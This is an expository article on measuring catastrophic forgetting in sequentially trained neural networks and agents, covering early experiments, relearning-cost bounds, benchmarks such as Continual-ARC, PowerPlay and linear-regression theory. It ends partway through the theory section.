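# Measuring catastrophic forgetting in sequentially trained agents

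## Sequential training and the loss of earlier skills

Catastrophic forgetting is a large, rapid loss of skill at earlier tasks when a learning system trains on later ones. Artificial neural networks are especially prone to it, and it is the central obstacle in continual learning, the study of machine learning systems that acquire one skill after another. According to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024), when new data arrive after an expensive training run, updating the network on the new data alone does not work, and practitioners in industry tend to retrain the whole network from scratch at intervals instead.

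Researchers measure the loss in two main ways. They record how far the score on an old task has dropped, or how much training it takes to restore that score. An upper limit on the amount of retraining can also serve as a definition of forgetting. Both approaches use the same terms.

A *task* is a problem with its own data or environment and a score that rates each attempt. An *agent* is a system that acts in an environment and adjusts its behavior to the results. Examples include a program that plays video games and a language model that runs commands on a computer. Much of the evidence on forgetting comes from simpler networks that only label pictures or predict numbers, but the same terms apply.

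*Sequential training* means training on tasks one after another, without mixing all their data together. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formal definition. Tasks arrive in an order T₁ to T_K, each with its own data and loss, a number that grows with the model's errors. While the model trains on task k, data from earlier tasks is unavailable or available only in restricted form. The aim is to keep the total loss over all tasks so far low. Real environments often lack clear boundaries between tasks, and some experiments let one task change gradually into the next.

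A *mastery criterion* sets the score that counts as solving a task and how long the agent must maintain it, for instance ninety wins in a hundred consecutive games. Without one, "learned" and "relearned" have no definite meaning, so researchers cannot compare how much training it takes to learn a task and to relearn it.

### Interference in shared weights

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. For each weight, the training algorithm computes the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly; the list of these rates is the gradient. The algorithm then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The network uses the same weights for every task, so a shift that improves its outputs on a new task generally changes its outputs on an old one.

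A model with two weights is enough to show forgetting. It takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and returns w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Task A is to output 4 for the input (1, 0), and task B is to output 2 for the input (1, 1). The loss on each task is half the squared error, and both weights start at zero.

Training on A raises w₁ to 4 and leaves w₂ unchanged, because the second input is zero. On task B the model then returns 4, which is 2 too high. Both of B's inputs are 1, so the gradient lowers both weights equally until w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1, where the output on B is correct. Task A depends only on w₁, so its output falls from 4 to 3 and its loss rises from 0 to 0.5.

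| Stage | w₁ | w₂ | Output on A (target 4) | Output on B (target 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training on A | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| After training on B | 3 | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| After training on A and B mixed | 4 | −2 | 4 | 2 |

*Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) gives a general rule for how one small training step affects the loss on an old task. If the step moves the weights by −ηu, where η is the step size and u is the direction of the update, the old task's loss changes by about −η(g · u), where g is that task's gradient. The loss therefore rises when g · u is negative. In ordinary training, u is the new task's gradient, so the effect on the old task depends on whether the two gradients agree. In *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, Riemer, Cases and colleagues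 (2018) define transfer between two examples as a positive product of their gradients and interference as a negative one.

When A is perfectly learned, its gradient is zero, so the first-order term vanishes and the damage depends on curvature, or how steeply A's loss climbs as the weights leave the minimum. In the example, A's loss is steep along w₁ and flat along w₂, so although both weights were lowered by 1, all the damage came from the change in w₁. *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) compared real updates with random changes to the weights. The random changes caused negligible forgetting. Updates for a new task lined up with the directions to which the old task was most sensitive, rather than the flat ones, and this alignment amplified the forgetting by a factor of about a thousand.

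### The experiments of 1989 and 1990

Researchers knew early on that new learning would disturb old learning in such networks, but they expected the disturbance to be mild. Hinton and colleagues suggested in 1986 that the many small weight changes made for a new task would have effects on earlier tasks that mostly cancelled out.

In 1989, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen used simple addition to test whether a network loses earlier skills when it learns new ones. They trained a network on 17 sums involving a one (1 + 1 up to 9 + 1, and 1 + 2 up to 1 + 9) until it answered all of them correctly, then trained it on 17 sums involving a two. Within one to five trials on the twos, correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five trials later the figure was 1%, and by the fifteenth trial it was zero. At first, the network also did badly on 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, even though they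 belonged to both sets.

A second experiment allowed a direct comparison with people. In 1959 Barnes and Underwood had asked volunteers to learn a list of nonsense syllables, each paired with an adjective, and then a second list that paired the same syllables with different adjectives. The volunteers forgot the first list gradually and could still recall more than half of it after thoroughly learning the second. McCloskey and Cohen gave their network an equivalent pair of lists, with an extra input to indicate which list applied. The network lost almost all of the first list before it got anything right on the second. The word "catastrophic" originally referred to this gap between network and human. McCloskey and Cohen varied the size of the network, the learning rate, the amount of practice on the first list and other factors, but no change reduced the interference to a satisfactory level.

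Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, reached a similar conclusion with networks that studied items in sequence and then had to tell studied items from new ones. The networks rapidly forgot well-learned items as they studied others. Their ability to tell old items from new also declined or fluctuated as learning continued, whereas in people it improves. Ratcliff tried several variants, including one with memories already in place before the test and one with information about context, but none solved these two problems.

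These were small networks learning mostly arbitrary pairings, and the result depends on the network as well as on the order of training. *Model architecture can transform catastrophic forgetting into positive transfer* (2021) returned to the addition sums with a different network, trained for 2,000 steps on each set. The loss on the ones kept falling while the model trained on the twos. This is positive *backward transfer*, the effect of learning a later task on performance on an earlier one. *Forward transfer* is the effect of earlier learning on later tasks. Either can be negative, and catastrophic forgetting is in effect severe negative backward transfer.

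### Mixed training and the question of capacity

McCloskey and Cohen's network had no trouble learning the two word lists when it trained on both together. Van de Ven and colleagues treat this as decisive evidence that its failure when trained on them in sequence cannot come from a lack of capacity, because a network that can learn both tasks from interleaved examples evidently has room for both.

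The two-weight model illustrates the reason. The weights w₁ = 4 and w₂ = −2 solve both tasks exactly, but training on B alone stops at w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1, which satisfies B equally well and is closer to where that training began. In mixed training, any drop in w₁ raises the loss on A, so the next step on A pushes w₁ back up, and w₂ eventually makes the whole correction that B requires. Slow alternation also converges to the shared solution in this case. After the model trains on A and then B a second time, the error on A is 0.5 instead of 1, and it halves with every further round.

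*Stochastic consolidation of lifelong memory* separates the machine-learning problem from the one in models of long-term memory, where there is too much to store and forgetting would occur even if all the data were present at once. Forgetting is also unavoidable when tasks contradict each other. *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) first trains a network to return 1 on one input and 0 on another, then reverses both targets. No single set of weights can satisfy both sets of targets, and mixing the data would only produce a compromise. This is a clean way to study interference, but it cannot measure how much of the loss was avoidable. Measuring avoidable forgetting requires tasks that one set of weights could solve together, or an input that indicates which task applies.

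If mixed training works, the obvious remedy is *replay*, which adds stored or regenerated examples of earlier tasks to later training. Riemer and colleagues use a fixed-size buffer, filled so that after N examples, each has a probability of being in it equal to the buffer's size divided by N. The buffer then approximates a fair sample of everything so far, but the approximation worsens as N grows because the buffer's size is fixed. Storing every example and training on them all repeatedly brings back the storage and computation that continual learning was meant to remove.

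### Stability against plasticity

Freezing an agent's weights preserves all its old skills but prevents it from learning new ones. In *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013) describe how too much plasticity causes new learning to constantly erase the old, while too much stability lets in hardly any new information.

In the two-weight model, freezing w₁ at 4 during training on B makes w₂ fall to −2, which solves both tasks. Several practical methods follow this idea. Some penalize changes to weights that matter for old tasks, and others remove the part of each update that lies along stored gradients of old tasks. But later tasks cannot use the protected directions. When tasks share weights, learning one can also improve performance on another. Riemer and colleagues point out that the potential for this transfer is greatest when sharing is greatest, so a method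 that separates tasks to avoid interference also loses some transfer.

Long training can also reduce a network's capacity to learn anything new, even when nothing deliberately protects its earlier skills. This decline is called *loss of plasticity*. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) distinguishes it from forgetting, which erases old knowledge rather than blocking the acquisition of new knowledge. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) measures it by checking how well a model that has already trained for a long time can improve on new data within a fixed training budget. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, found the decline much less severe when tasks changed gradually, so part of it may come from the abrupt switches that experimenters favor. Loss of plasticity can be mistaken for forgetting,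 because an agent that takes a long time to relearn an old game may have forgotten that game or may have become slow at learning any game.

Researchers disagree about whether large pretrained models still have the catastrophic forgetting problem described in 1989. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that scale and broad pretraining have greatly reduced interference, since language models pass through several very different training stages and training would fail if each stage wiped out the one before. That seems right, but training could succeed overall even if models lost some earlier skills. Hou and colleagues cite experiments on models with one to seven billion weights in which continued fine-tuning eroded knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension, with greater losses in the larger models.

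### Three questions about a lost skill

Some of the disagreement arises because "has the agent forgotten?" can mean three different things.

Retention is how well the agent performs an earlier task after later training and before any retraining on that task. McCloskey and Cohen's figures for the ones sums measure only retention.

The two-weight model shows that a skill can be largely retained and still take many steps to restore. Suppose the mastery criterion is an error of 0.05 or less and the step size is 0.1. Learning A the first time, from an error of 4, takes 42 steps. After training on B, the error on A is only 1, a quarter of its initial value, but returning to the criterion takes 29 steps, more than two thirds of the original number. Each step removes a tenth of the remaining error, so most of the steps are needed after the error has already fallen to 1. A large network can show the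 opposite pattern, scoring near zero on the earlier task but relearning it quickly.

*Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) trained image classifiers on one task and then another, and performance on the first fell. The researchers then fitted a simple linear model to the networks' internal activations on images from the first task. For two standard designs, ResNet and VGG, the linear model came within about a percentage point of the accuracy before forgetting. It relied more on the earlier layers than a linear model fitted before training on the second task. Much of the information was still in the networks, but the final layers no longer used it. This makes it more plausible that a network could relearn the task with little training, but does not guarantee it.

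All of this concerns skills stored in weights, but an agent may keep some of its skills elsewhere. Hou and colleagues count stored memories, libraries of reusable skills and written rules of procedure as places where learning can accumulate. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, likewise separates information held in text or databases from information held in weights and activations. The agent in *Memento-Skills* (2026) never changes its weights. For each new task, it retrieves a relevant skill from an external store, carries it out with the fixed language model, and uses the feedback to revise the store.

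An agent that learns by storing programs and notes, without gradient steps, is not subject to gradient interference, but it can still stop solving a task it used to solve. A revision may break a stored program that worked, the search may miss the right note, or the collection may become too large for the model to read at once. The same three questions apply, but restoring the skill may only require finding a file.

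## Forgetting defined by the cost of re-solving an earlier task

Researchers train an agent on a task until it meets the mastery criterion, train it on other tasks, then return to the original task and measure how much training it needs to meet the same criterion again. *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in AI* traces this relearning measure to the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus. Defining forgetting by the training needed to re-solve a task sets a limit on that amount.

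Let F(i) be the *first-learning cost* of task i: the steps, samples or compute that the agent needs to reach the mastery criterion the first time. Let R(i, n) be its *relearning cost*, the amount it needs to reach the same criterion again after training on task n. The agent avoids catastrophic forgetting if

R(i, n) ≤ c · F(i)

for every n and every earlier task i, where the *constant factor* c is the same for all of them. This is a formalization of the relearning measure, not a standard definition from the literature. The *relearning ratio* is R(i, n) divided by F(i). One minus the ratio is the *savings*, the share of the original cost that the agent avoids the second time. In the two-weight model, returning to task A took 29 steps against 42 originally, which gives a ratio of 0.69 and savings of 0.31.

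If c could vary with i and n, any agent able to recover at all would satisfy the inequality, because c could equal whatever ratio the agent showed. A fixed c rules out an agent that recovers its latest skill at 5% of the original cost but needs the full original cost to recover one it learned fifty tasks ago. Computer scientists similarly judge online algorithms, which must act without knowing future requests, by bounding the ratio of the algorithm's cost to that of an ideal algorithm that knows the requests in advance. The inequality here instead compares the agent's cost with its own earlier cost.

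Retraining on one old task changes the weights and may disturb the others, so each R(i, n) should be measured on a separate copy of the agent saved after task n. The bound then applies to each task separately and does not limit the total retraining needed to have every skill ready at once.

Most published definitions of forgetting concern scores or behavior rather than the cost of re-solving a task. *Cumulative Learning* (Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues) defines catastrophic forgetting by how much a system loses and sets no limit on the cost of recovery. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) builds its theory on whether a learner's behavior stays consistent from one update to the next. *ARROW* (2026), which tests a replay method for reinforcement learning, defines recovery as the performance an agent has regained by the end of a second training period on a task. It therefore measures the score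 after a fixed amount of training, whereas the cost bound concerns how much training an agent needs to reach a given score. Two agents that both return to full performance by the end of the period have the same recovery under *ARROW*, even if one got there in a tenth of the time.

Several researchers have wanted a measure of recovery speed. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists avoiding catastrophic forgetting and relearning quickly as separate behaviors that existing metrics track. *Design Principles for Lifelong Learning AI Accelerators* (2023) lists the time an agent takes to recover after a change of task as a possible metric. According to *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (2023), a lifelong learner must recover quickly when it returns to a task on which its performance has degraded, but the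 researchers tried and failed to turn this requirement into a metric.

The cost bound does not distinguish between avoiding forgetting and relearning quickly. An agent that scores zero when it returns to a task but recovers almost at once has not forgotten catastrophically under this definition. That is reasonable for an agent with time to practice, but a robot that has to perform immediately needs a good score on return, however quickly it can relearn. The case for measuring cost is strongest when an agent can check its own answers. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) argues that such an agent will eventually find a correct solution, so past learning shortens the search rather than improving accuracy.

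### The reset agent and the size of the constant

An agent that restores its initial weights before every task retains nothing, so each return to a task costs the same as the first visit, or the same on average if training involves chance. Then R(i, n) = F(i), and the agent meets the bound at c = 1 despite forgetting everything. To exclude total forgetting, c has to be well below 1, because a lucky run or a little general practice can reduce the cost of a return by 10% even when the agent retains nothing specific to the task.

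Some agents fail even at c = 1, because an agent that has lost plasticity may take longer to relearn a task than it took to learn it. Such an agent would do better to restart from its initial weights, which it can do by keeping a copy of them and simulating a reset. Meeting the bound at c = 1 shows that past training has done no net harm to the agent's ability to solve the task again.

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) turns the comparison with a reset agent into a benchmark. Its tasks come from ARC, a collection of puzzles in which the solver must infer from examples the hidden rule that turns one grid into another. The main version presents 200 puzzles based on 25 rules. Each rule comes up eight times, in short bursts about thirty puzzles apart, and always with a new grid, so a stored answer is useless. The agent has a budget of 16 units per puzzle. Each wrong answer and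 each example it requests uses one unit, and failing to solve the puzzle counts as using all 16.

Lenton and colleagues run each agent normally and then again with its memory wiped before every puzzle. They calculate the share learned by dividing the reduction in cost from the wiped run to the normal run by the largest reduction that any memory could give. An agent with perfect memory would incur the wiped agent's cost the first time each rule appeared and no cost after that.

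In a simple case, the share learned equals the savings. Suppose a rule appears k times. Solving it costs F every time for the wiped agent, but for the normal agent it costs F the first time and rF on each return. The wiped run then costs kF, the normal run costs F + (k − 1)rF, and a run with perfect memory would cost F. The share learned is (k − 1)(1 − r)F divided by (k − 1)F, or 1 − r. The wiped agent scores 0. In practice, the share also includes any improvement on rules the agent meets for the first time. An agent using the language model GLM-5.3 Flash scored 0.12 when it managed its own notes, with a margin of error that included zero. It scored 0.62 when it also had expert instructions to check, save and reuse a program for each rule.

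Under this definition, all the information about forgetting is in the constant factor c, which theoretical computer science often ignores. Universal search methods try possible programs, giving more time to the likelier ones, until one solves the problem. The theory of universal search treats two methods as equally good if their running times differ only by a constant factor. Schmidhuber (2004), in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, points out that by this standard, learning from earlier searches gains nothing, because its whole benefit is a smaller constant. Likewise, a theory of forgetting that left c unspecified could not distinguish a reset agent from one with an excellent memory.

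Even a small c may require little memory. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* proves that if experience shortens the description of a solution by Δ bits, universal search finds that solution 2^Δ times faster. By this formula, a relearning ratio of 0.1 requires only about 3.3 bits of retained information, even if the full solution is fifty bits long. The figure does not carry over to neural networks, because gradient training does not work like a search through programs. Still, it shows that an agent can save 90% of the relearning cost without having retained 90% of the skill.

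Dividing by the reference cost F(i) can also penalize fast learners, because F(i) falls as an agent gets better at learning. Suppose one agent learns its sixth task in 100,000 steps, thanks to the previous five, and later relearns it in 50,000. Another agent takes 1,000,000 steps to learn the same task and 200,000 to relearn it. The first agent is faster both times, but its ratio is 0.5 and the second agent's is 0.2. Researchers can avoid this by taking F(i) from a separate agent trained only on task i, which *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* calls a single-task expert. Every agent then faces the same limit, though an agent may meet it through general experience without remembering the task.

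### Starting the count from mastery

A different reference is G(i), the cost of task i to an agent that has just mastered it. With this reference, c can sensibly be above 1. If c = 3, the task never costs more than three times G(i), however much the agent has learned since.

An agent that has just mastered a task needs no retraining on it. If only retraining counts as cost, G(i) is therefore zero, and so is the bound c · G(i) for every constant c. Even one step of retraining later exceeds that bound, so any agent that forgets even slightly fails.

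One solution is to also count the steps needed to perform the task. Suppose the mastery criterion is ninety wins in a hundred consecutive games, and each game lasts 500 steps. Even an agent that plays perfectly needs 50,000 steps to meet it, so G(i) = 50,000. With c = 3, the agent may use 150,000 steps on its return. The final hundred games take 50,000 of these, leaving 100,000 for retraining. This works if performing a task takes a reasonable share of the time it took to learn. If a task takes a million steps to learn and ten to perform, the agent would get almost no steps for retraining.

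The bound can instead include a fixed allowance b, so that R(i, n) ≤ c · G(i) + b. If only retraining counts, this reduces to R(i, n) ≤ b, and the agent may take up to b steps to restore any skill. This bound is weak for tasks that are quick to learn. With b = 50,000, an agent can completely forget every task that took fewer than 50,000 steps to learn and still meet the bound.

Universal search involves the same choice between a multiplier and an allowance. *The New AI* describes a method called LSEARCH, whose running time is within a factor of 1/P(p) of the fastest program's, where P(p) is the probability that the search initially assigns to that program. HSEARCH reduces the factor to barely above 1 but adds a fixed amount of time for searching through proofs. *The New AI* describes additive constants as generally preferable, but warns that either kind of constant can be large enough to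 make a method impractical. For forgetting, an additive allowance matters little on tasks that take a long time to solve and can excuse complete forgetting on quick ones, so it makes sense to report the relearning cost itself alongside the ratio. Lenton and colleagues make a similar point about their benchmark. An agent that goes from 2% of the budget to 1% halves its use but saves only one percentage point, while an agent that goes from 100% to 90% saves ten points and still uses nearly the whole budget.

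### Worst cases, averages and long sequences

The bound applies to the worst case over all tasks and all points in the sequence. An average is easier to estimate, but it can be low even when the agent has completely forgotten a task. If an agent retains 99 tasks perfectly and has to relearn one from scratch, its average ratio is 0.01 and its worst is 1.

There is also more than one way to average relearning ratios across tasks. Suppose one task took 10,000 steps to learn and needs 10,000 again, while another took 1,000,000 and needs 100,000. The mean of the two ratios is 0.55. Dividing total relearning steps by total first-learning steps gives 0.11, because the longer task dominates both totals. The mean ratio is more informative about how reliably skills last, and the ratio of totals is more informative about how much training the operator must repeat.

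A single unlucky training run can break a worst-case bound, and no experiment can cover every n. An experiment can only provide the largest ratio observed over a stated number of tasks and runs. Claims about longer sequences are extrapolations and can be badly wrong. For example, if the ratio starts at zero and rises by 0.01 with each additional task, it is 0.05 after five tasks, well within a limit of c = 0.1, but reaches 1 after a hundred.

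A bound in which c grows with n is weaker, but it may still be useful if c grows slowly. With c = 0.05 · log₂ n, the limit is about 0.5 after a thousand tasks and about 1 after a million. For an agent trained on only a few hundred tasks, this bound might be no worse in practice than one with a fixed constant.

The ratio can also fall over time. *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019) introduced ten visual tasks one by one and retrained a network on the earlier ones after adding each new task. The effort needed to restore a task fell roughly as a power of the number of times the network had trained on it. R(i, n) therefore depends on how often the agent has returned to task i as well as on n, and a report of the ratio should give the number of returns. The second task interfered strongly with the first, but later tasks did not have this effect, so an experiment that stopped after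 two tasks would have overstated the interference in a longer sequence.

Even when the constant c looks strict, an agent with many skills can need a lot of retraining. Suppose each of 100 tasks takes an amount of training F to learn and 0.1F to relearn, so c = 0.1. Relearning all of them once takes 10F, as much training as learning ten new tasks. If the agent relearns every earlier task after each new one, it will have relearned tasks 4,950 times by the time it has learned all 100. That takes 495F, on top of the 100F for learning the tasks in the first place. For relearning n tasks to take no more training than learning one new task, c would have to be at most 1/n.

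These sums are valid only if restoring one skill leaves the others intact, which the bound does not guarantee. Restoring several skills together may take less training than the sum if the tasks share useful structure, or more if they interfere. This matters only to operators who need all the old skills at once rather than one at a time, and they have to measure the training required for joint restoration directly.

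### A worked example

An agent takes 1,000,000 steps to learn task A. After it learns five other tasks, its score on A is close to zero, so a measure of retention would show an almost complete loss. When it trains on A again, it meets the original criterion in 200,000 steps. The relearning ratio is 0.2, so the agent meets the bound for A if c is at least 0.2. This result can refute a claim that the agent meets a stricter bound, but it cannot establish that the agent meets the bound on every task.

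The agent may have saved the 800,000 steps without remembering A, because the five other tasks could have taught it general skills that make A easier. To find out, researchers can train a *matched control*, a system with the same training history except that it was not trained on A. If the control then needs 300,000 steps to learn A, experience with the other tasks is enough to save 700,000 steps, and having learned A before saves only another 100,000. Compared with the control, the agent's ratio is 200,000/300,000, or 0.67.

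This way of dividing the savings gives the other tasks full credit for anything the agent could learn from either them or A, because the control has learned it too. The 100,000 steps therefore measure what learning A added to everything else the agent knew, which may be less than the agent originally learned from A.

A control can also show that an agent failed the bound for a reason other than forgetting. Suppose the agent had needed 1,200,000 steps to relearn A, and the control had needed 2,000,000 to learn it. The agent would fail the bound even at c = 1, but its earlier training on A would still have let it reach the solution in 800,000 fewer steps than the control. Its failure would be due to loss of plasticity rather than forgetting A, since training on the five other tasks made both systems slow learners.

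*Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026) shows how careful a good control must be. Zhou taught invented facts to a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. One copy of the model learned a given fact, while a control copy trained for the same number of steps on the same names, possible answers and sentence patterns, but never saw the fact itself. Both copies then went through identical training on other new facts before Zhou trained them on the original fact. Each fact was a learned fact in one run and a control fact in another, so the facts' difficulty could not explain the difference between the copies.

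The copy that had learned the fact needed about 18% fewer updates to relearn it than the model needed to learn a fact it had never seen. For task A, the equivalent saving is 10%, or 100,000 of the original 1,000,000 steps. Zhou also trained a third copy to give a wrong answer to the same question. This copy had no detectable advantage over the control, so just practicing answering that question probably does not explain the savings. The copy that had learned the fact still somewhat favored the right answer when retraining began, but its advantage remained after Zhou adjusted for this head start.

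Whether task A counts as forgotten also depends on the mastery criterion and the unit of cost. Suppose the agent took 400,000 steps of play to reach half its original score when it first learned A, but only 20,000 when it relearned it. Suppose also that it made one weight update every four steps the first time, but one every step the second time. The results then vary as follows:

| How A is measured | Reference cost | Relearning cost | Ratio | c = 0.1 | c = 0.25 | c = 0.7 |
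|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original criterion, steps of play | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 0.20 | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Half the original score, steps of play | 400,000 | 20,000 | 0.05 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Original criterion, weight updates | 250,000 | 200,000 | 0.80 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Original criterion, steps of play, matched control as reference | 300,000 | 200,000 | 0.67 | Fails | Fails | Passes |

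Steps of play are the natural unit for measuring relearning in a robot, because gathering experience is slow and wears out the robot's parts. Weight updates are closer to the real cost when the game runs on a fast simulator and most of the expense is computation.

The two-weight model shows how the criterion affects the ratio. Raising the allowed error from 0.05 to 0.5 cuts learning task A to 20 steps and relearning it to 7, and the ratio falls from 0.69 to 0.35. With an allowed error of 0.005, learning takes 64 steps and relearning takes 51, a ratio of 0.80. Relearning takes 13 fewer steps in each case, because the model starts with a lower error when it returns to the task but then learns at the same rate as before. A stricter criterion adds the same number of steps to both learning and relearning, which pushes the ratio toward 1. Researchers should therefore fix the criterion before seeing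 the results, because choosing it afterward would let them choose the conclusion. To measure how fast agents learn, *ARROW* uses a threshold of 85% of the best median performance that any method in the comparison reaches. This is convenient for ranking methods, but if the same rule set the mastery criterion, adding one strong competitor could change every other agent's ratio.

The bound also leaves out the training steps the agent uses to prevent forgetting. Suppose it had used replay and practiced A for 50,000 steps during each of the five later tasks. It might then need no steps to relearn A, but it would have used 250,000 steps on prevention, more than the 200,000 it needed to recover without any. Prevention is still worthwhile if the agent has to perform A at short notice or return to it often. For a task that may never come up again, it can take fewer steps to let the agent forget and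 relearn it if needed.

### PowerPlay as the strict case

*POWERPLAY* (Schmidhuber, 2011) sets out a framework for a system that invents its own tasks, checks each proposed change to its solver for forgetting, and rejects any change that causes it. The solver is the program or neural network that attempts the tasks. A separate search procedure generates candidate programs and gives each a limited time to invent a task, modify the solver, and show that the modification works. The modified solver must solve every earlier task as well as the new one, which the old solver must be unable to solve. The search accepts the first candidate that succeeds, adds its task to the earlier ones, and starts again.

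Each task description contains an identifier, a test of success, a maximum number of time steps and a maximum size for the solver. A modified solver that still gets the right answer but exceeds the time limit fails that task, and the search rejects it. Solving an old task faster can count as a new task, and PowerPlay can require the improvement to exceed a set margin.

In terms of the cost bound, PowerPlay takes the moment of mastery as its reference and allows no retraining. It does not adopt a solver that would need to relearn anything. This guarantee is narrower in a changing or partly hidden environment, where PowerPlay cannot recreate the original conditions. It instead replays the recorded inputs and checks that the new solver responds with the same actions. Schmidhuber treats reaching the same goal in a changed environment as a different task, even if the only change is noise in the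 inputs.

The price of the guarantee is the check itself. With 100 earlier tasks of 500 steps each, a full test takes 50,000 steps, and the search may have to test many candidates before one passes. Schmidhuber describes several ways to reduce this:

- The system can keep a list, for each part of the solver, of the tasks that use it. After a modification, it retests only the tasks that depend on the changed parts.
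- It can freeze every part that an earlier solution uses and only add new parts. If each task identifier then calls its own new part, all the old solutions keep working and the check becomes trivial. But the solver has to add new code even for a task that its existing code could already handle.
- It can search for a mathematical proof that the new solver still handles all the old tasks, which may be quicker than running them.

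The search also favors modifications that are quick to check, because it accepts the first valid combination of task and solver it finds. A change that affects few earlier tasks takes less time to validate, so the search tends to accept it.

Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2012), in *First Experiments with POWERPLAY*, tested the idea on two kinds of neural network. In the simpler experiment, a network assigned one of two labels to points in a square. Each new task was either to label a point the network got wrong or to simplify the network without losing any earlier answer. The boundary between the two labels began as a nearly straight line and grew more complicated as the tasks accumulated.

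In the other experiment, a recurrent network moved a small viewing window over a photograph of the city of Lugano. For each task, it received a set of input numbers and had to stop in a particular internal state, usually after a series of movements. In one run, it learned 340 tasks, of which 67 were new skills and the rest successful simplifications. The 67 skills took less than eight hours on an ordinary PC. The system accepted a new skill only if the network could still reproduce the saved final states of all its earlier skills.

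The network had 1,120 connections and typically used about 600 of them for a task. The search changed one to fifteen weights at a time, and successful changes altered 2.9 on average. So a new skill mostly reused existing weights, and a typical change left many earlier solutions unaffected. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that the search time for new skills need not grow in proportion to the number of old ones.

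That conclusion holds for tasks that the system chooses itself. PowerPlay selects tasks partly because they are easy to add without disturbing earlier ones, and the experiments included no tasks from outside. A task supplied by a user may require changes to weights that most earlier skills depend on. About 110 connections carried the network's inputs and were used for every task, so changing any of them would mean retesting the whole repertoire. Schmidhuber also expects that inventing new tasks without forgetting old ones will become harder over time.

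A second version of PowerPlay allows some forgetting. It removes the time and size limits from the individual tasks and gives the solver a total cost over all tasks so far, such as

L(s) + α · Σ [t(T) − r(T)].

L(s) is the length of the solver s, t(T) is the time it takes on task T, r(T) is the reward for solving that task, and α weights time against length. A task the solver cannot do counts as taking the maximum time. PowerPlay accepts a new solver if it reduces the total by more than a small margin ε.

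An example that ignores the length and the rewards and sets α to 1 shows how this permits forgetting. Suppose the solver has ten tasks that take 50 steps each, for a total of 500, and the maximum time is 100. A modified solver loses one task completely, which counts as 100 steps, but does the other nine in 44 steps each, for a total of 100 + 396 = 496. If ε is less than 4, PowerPlay accepts the modification. The rewards can make such a loss count for more, and Schmidhuber suggests variants that protect the more valuable parts of the solver. But this version limits only the total, so it still allows the loss of a single task, just as an average would. The total also includes the time needed to perform the tasks but not the time needed to relearn a lost one, so PowerPlay would accept the modified solver in the example however long the lost skill took to learn.

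Schmidhuber also proposes accepting a new task if the system can show that the probability of forgetting any earlier solution is below a set threshold. This doesn't require a complete proof and suits environments where repeated trials give slightly different results. But the risk accumulates across tasks. If each new task has an independent 1% risk of losing some earlier solution, the chance of learning 100 new tasks without a loss is about 37%.

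An agent may not be able to retain everything indefinitely. Thórisson and colleagues argue that a system that cannot forget will eventually run out of memory and become too slow as its knowledge grows. They recommend selective forgetting, in which a system discards what is wrong, redundant or no longer useful. A uniform limit on relearning cost does not distinguish these losses from harmful ones. To allow for deliberate forgetting, the designer would have to specify which tasks the limit covers, or set each task's limit according to how likely the task is to return.

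## What mathematical results say about forgetting over a task sequence

PowerPlay prevents forgetting by testing old tasks before it accepts a change. Most of the theorems here concern a simpler learner, which trains on one task after another and does nothing to protect what it learned. They bound how large its errors on earlier tasks can become, and the bounds depend heavily on the order of the tasks.

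### Linear regression, one task at a time

*How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) analyzes models that multiply each input number by a weight and add up the results. There are d weights and T tasks, and the two-weight model is the case d = 2. Each task has a matrix X of inputs, with one row per example, and a list y of target outputs. The weights start at zero. At each iteration, the model trains on one task by gradient descent until it fits that task perfectly, without access to data from the others.

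Every task has fewer independent examples than there are weights, so many settings of the weights fit it. Evron and colleagues also assume that at least one setting, w*, fits all the tasks at once, which excludes tasks that contradict each other. They scale the problem so that w* has length at most 1 and multiplying by X never lengthens a vector.

They define forgetting after k iterations as the average squared error on the tasks seen so far:

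F(k) = (1/k) · Σ ‖Xₜwₖ − yₜ‖²

Here wₖ is the current set of weights, and the sum runs over the tasks (Xₜ, yₜ) at iterations t = 1 to k. The scaling keeps F(k) between 0 and 1. For a given order of tasks, Evron and colleagues consider the collection of tasks that makes F(k) largest. They call forgetting catastrophic if this worst case does not shrink to zero as k grows. The term therefore describes a long-run trend, so a model that forgets most of task A when it first trains on B does not forget catastrophically if that forgetting fades as the tasks repeat.

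The proofs treat each iteration as a projection. The weight settings that fit one task form a flat set, which is a line in the two-weight model, and gradient descent moves the weights to the nearest point of that set. All the sets contain w*, so by Pythagoras's theorem each iteration reduces the squared distance to w* by the square of the distance moved. In the two-weight model, the solutions of A form the line w₁ = 4 and those of B form the line w₁ + w₂ = 2, which cross at w* = (4, −2). After training on A, the weights are (4, 0), at a squared distance of 4 from w*. Training on B then moves them to (3, −1). The square of the distance moved is 2, so the squared distance to w* falls from 4 to 2.

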